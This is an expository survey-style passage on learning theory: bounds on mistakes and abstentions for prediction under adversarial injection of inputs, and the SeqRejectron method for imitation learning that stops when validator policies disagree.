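A learner could estimate the probabilities ρ_k from a modest number of inputs known to be genuine. The AbstainBoost algorithm has no such inputs, so it creates a separate expert for every set of rounds that might be genuine. The expert with the correct set makes only about d²·log T mistakes.

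The algorithm has to do nearly as well as this expert without knowing which one it is. It stops using any expert that makes more than a fixed number M of mistakes, ignores a certain number of each expert's first answers, and follows the majority of the remaining answers. An expert still in use after 100·M answers has been wrong on at most 1% of them, so the remaining experts that answer often are mostly right. The number of experts is enormous, but only its logarithm appears in the bounds.

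For any α between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost can be set to make on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, up to logarithmic factors, d²·T^(1−α) genuine abstentions over T rounds. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4). Yu and Blanchard also proved that, for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner makes at least on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) genuine abstentions. For a million rounds and on the order of T^(3/4) genuine abstentions, these bounds left the smallest possible number of mistakes anywhere from about 32 to about 32,000, ignoring constants.

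### Closing the gaps

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) closed this gap and improved the result for known P.

When P is known, the 2023 algorithm starts a new budget of mistakes at each level k. The new one combines all levels into a single quantity,

Θ(V) = Σ (from k = 0 to d) β^k·ρ_k(V),

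and abstains if both parts of V keep more than three quarters of it. The learner makes at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and at most 2T/β genuine abstentions on average. With d = 10, a million rounds and β = T, that is 480 mistakes and two abstentions. The proof for the 2023 algorithm allows about 1,500 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

When P is unknown, the learner replaces ρ_k with a sum over sets of earlier inputs. A frequency in the data seen so far would not work, because an adversary could insert many copies of one input and make the share of undecided inputs arbitrarily small without revealing anything new. A set is free if rules in C can label it in every possible way while fitting all labels outside it. Each free set of size j adds β^j to the sum, and the empty set adds 1. For a new input, the learner computes the sum under each possible label. It abstains if both results are above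 three quarters of the current sum, and otherwise gives the label with the larger result.

Each new input multiplies the sum by at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The sum never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5·βT mistakes.

To bound abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues count the inputs in a given history on which the learner would abstain if that input came last. For small β, there are at most about 2d/β of them. Each genuine input is equally likely to come last among those seen so far, so the learner abstains on the i-th one with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over i gives a bound of about (2d/β)·ln T, and giving older inputs more weight in the sum removes the logarithm. With β = √(d/T), both counts are of order √(dT).

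The table compares these results with the earlier ones. It omits constants, and it omits logarithmic factors in every row except the first. An adaptive adversary chooses its insertions in response to earlier rounds.

| Setting | Best earlier guarantee | Blanchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P known, any class | d²·log T mistakes, 6d abstentions | d·log T mistakes, 2 abstentions |
| P unknown, oblivious adversary, any class | T^(3α) mistakes, d²·T^(1−α) abstentions | T^α mistakes, d·T^(1−α) abstentions |
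| P unknown, adaptive adversary, halfspaces in n dimensions | T^(3α) mistakes, n^4.67·T^(1−α) abstentions | T^α + n⁵ mistakes, n⁵·T^(1−α) abstentions |
| P unknown, adaptive adversary, any class | none | none |

The bound in the second row is the best possible up to constants. Blanchard and colleagues extended the tree example to every d by running several copies side by side, and showed that some class forces a total of at least √(dT)/1,024. The constants still matter in practice, because for d = 10 and a million rounds this lower limit is only about three errors, while the proven upper bounds for the simpler, unweighted sum are about 11,000 mistakes and 39,000 genuine abstentions.

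Nobody knows whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable without P against an adaptive adversary. The argument about which input comes last fails in this setting, because changing the order of the genuine inputs would also change what the adversary inserts. The learners in the table are also slow, because computing the sum over free sets typically takes time exponential in d. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether an ERM oracle could help.

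### Copying an expert who acts step by step

In the sequences above, the learner's answers do not change the world, although an adversary may react to them. A self-driving car's actions, however, determine what it sees next. *Imitation learning* uses records of an expert to teach such a system a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, carry PQ learning over to this setting. The learner has complete records of the expert in a training environment, and records from a test environment that show the states but not the actions. For example, a company might have steering data from its own cars in one city, but only dashcam footage from another. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop, which must meet two conditions:

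- In the training environment, the policy stops before the end of an episode with probability at most ε. This corresponds to the rejection rate on P.
- In the test environment, its average cost before stopping is at most ε above the expert's cost over the same steps. This corresponds to the error rate on Q.

The simplest approach is to run Rejectron separately for each of the H steps in an episode. By the union bound, the errors and rejections of the steps add up, so each step needs limits about H times stricter. Rejectron's sample size grows with the inverse square of its limit, so the number of recorded episodes grows as H², and 100 steps would need 10,000 times as many recorded episodes as a single decision.

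Goel, Pei and Wang avoid this by checking whole episodes. Only the policy's first departure from the expert matters, because until then both take the same actions and so see states from the same distribution. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, has a version for deterministic policies.

1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all of the expert's recorded actions, and pick one of them to run.
2. Use the test records to choose a small set of the other remaining policies as validators.
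3. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

Suppose the third junction in the training city had a green sign, and the expert always turned right there. "Turn right at the third junction" and "turn right at the green sign" both fit the records. If the sign is at the fifth junction in the new city, the two policies disagree at the third. A car that follows one policy and uses the other as a validator stops there.

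The expert's own policy is among the remaining ones, so the validators should nearly always disagree with the chosen policy no later than the expert would. A few validators are enough for this. If an opponent draws a policy at random from some known distribution and the learner draws K validators from the same one, all K + 1 policies are interchangeable. The probability that the opponent's policy disagrees before any validator does is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), which is below 2% with 50 validators. The minimax theorem from game theory then gives a single random way of choosing K validators that does this well, on average over the test records, against every remaining policy.

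The number of validators does not depend on the length of the episode or the number of policies. For a class of a million policies, with a million records of each kind and up to 700 validators, the theorem limits stops to 1.9% of training episodes with 95% confidence. It also limits the extra cost in the test environment to 6.9% of the highest possible cost of an episode, at the same confidence. Both limits are the same for episodes of 10 steps as for episodes of 10,000.

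The length H can still matter indirectly. If every step can add cost, the maximum total cost grows with H. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of the number of policies grows with H, and so does the number of records needed. The results that Goel, Pei and Wang list are theorems, not measurements on cars or robots.

As in PQ learning, the policy may stop often in the test environment. If the training and test environments are close in total variation distance, a limit on stops carries over with an extra penalty, because the policy's actions can lead it into unfamiliar states before a validator disagrees.

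An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to copy, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. In this case, the algorithm adds up the small differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Even for one-step episodes, any learner that picks its policy from the class needs on the order of 1/ε³ labelled records, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies. The best general guarantee requires about 1/ε⁵.

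Counting costs only up to the stop can miss a serious failure, because a car could stop just after getting into a position from which nobody can recover. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also study a version in which the expert takes over at the stop, and they compare costs over the whole episode. SeqRejectron has a guarantee for this version too, and it is stronger than the one for costs before the stop if randomness in the expert's actions has little effect on the cost.
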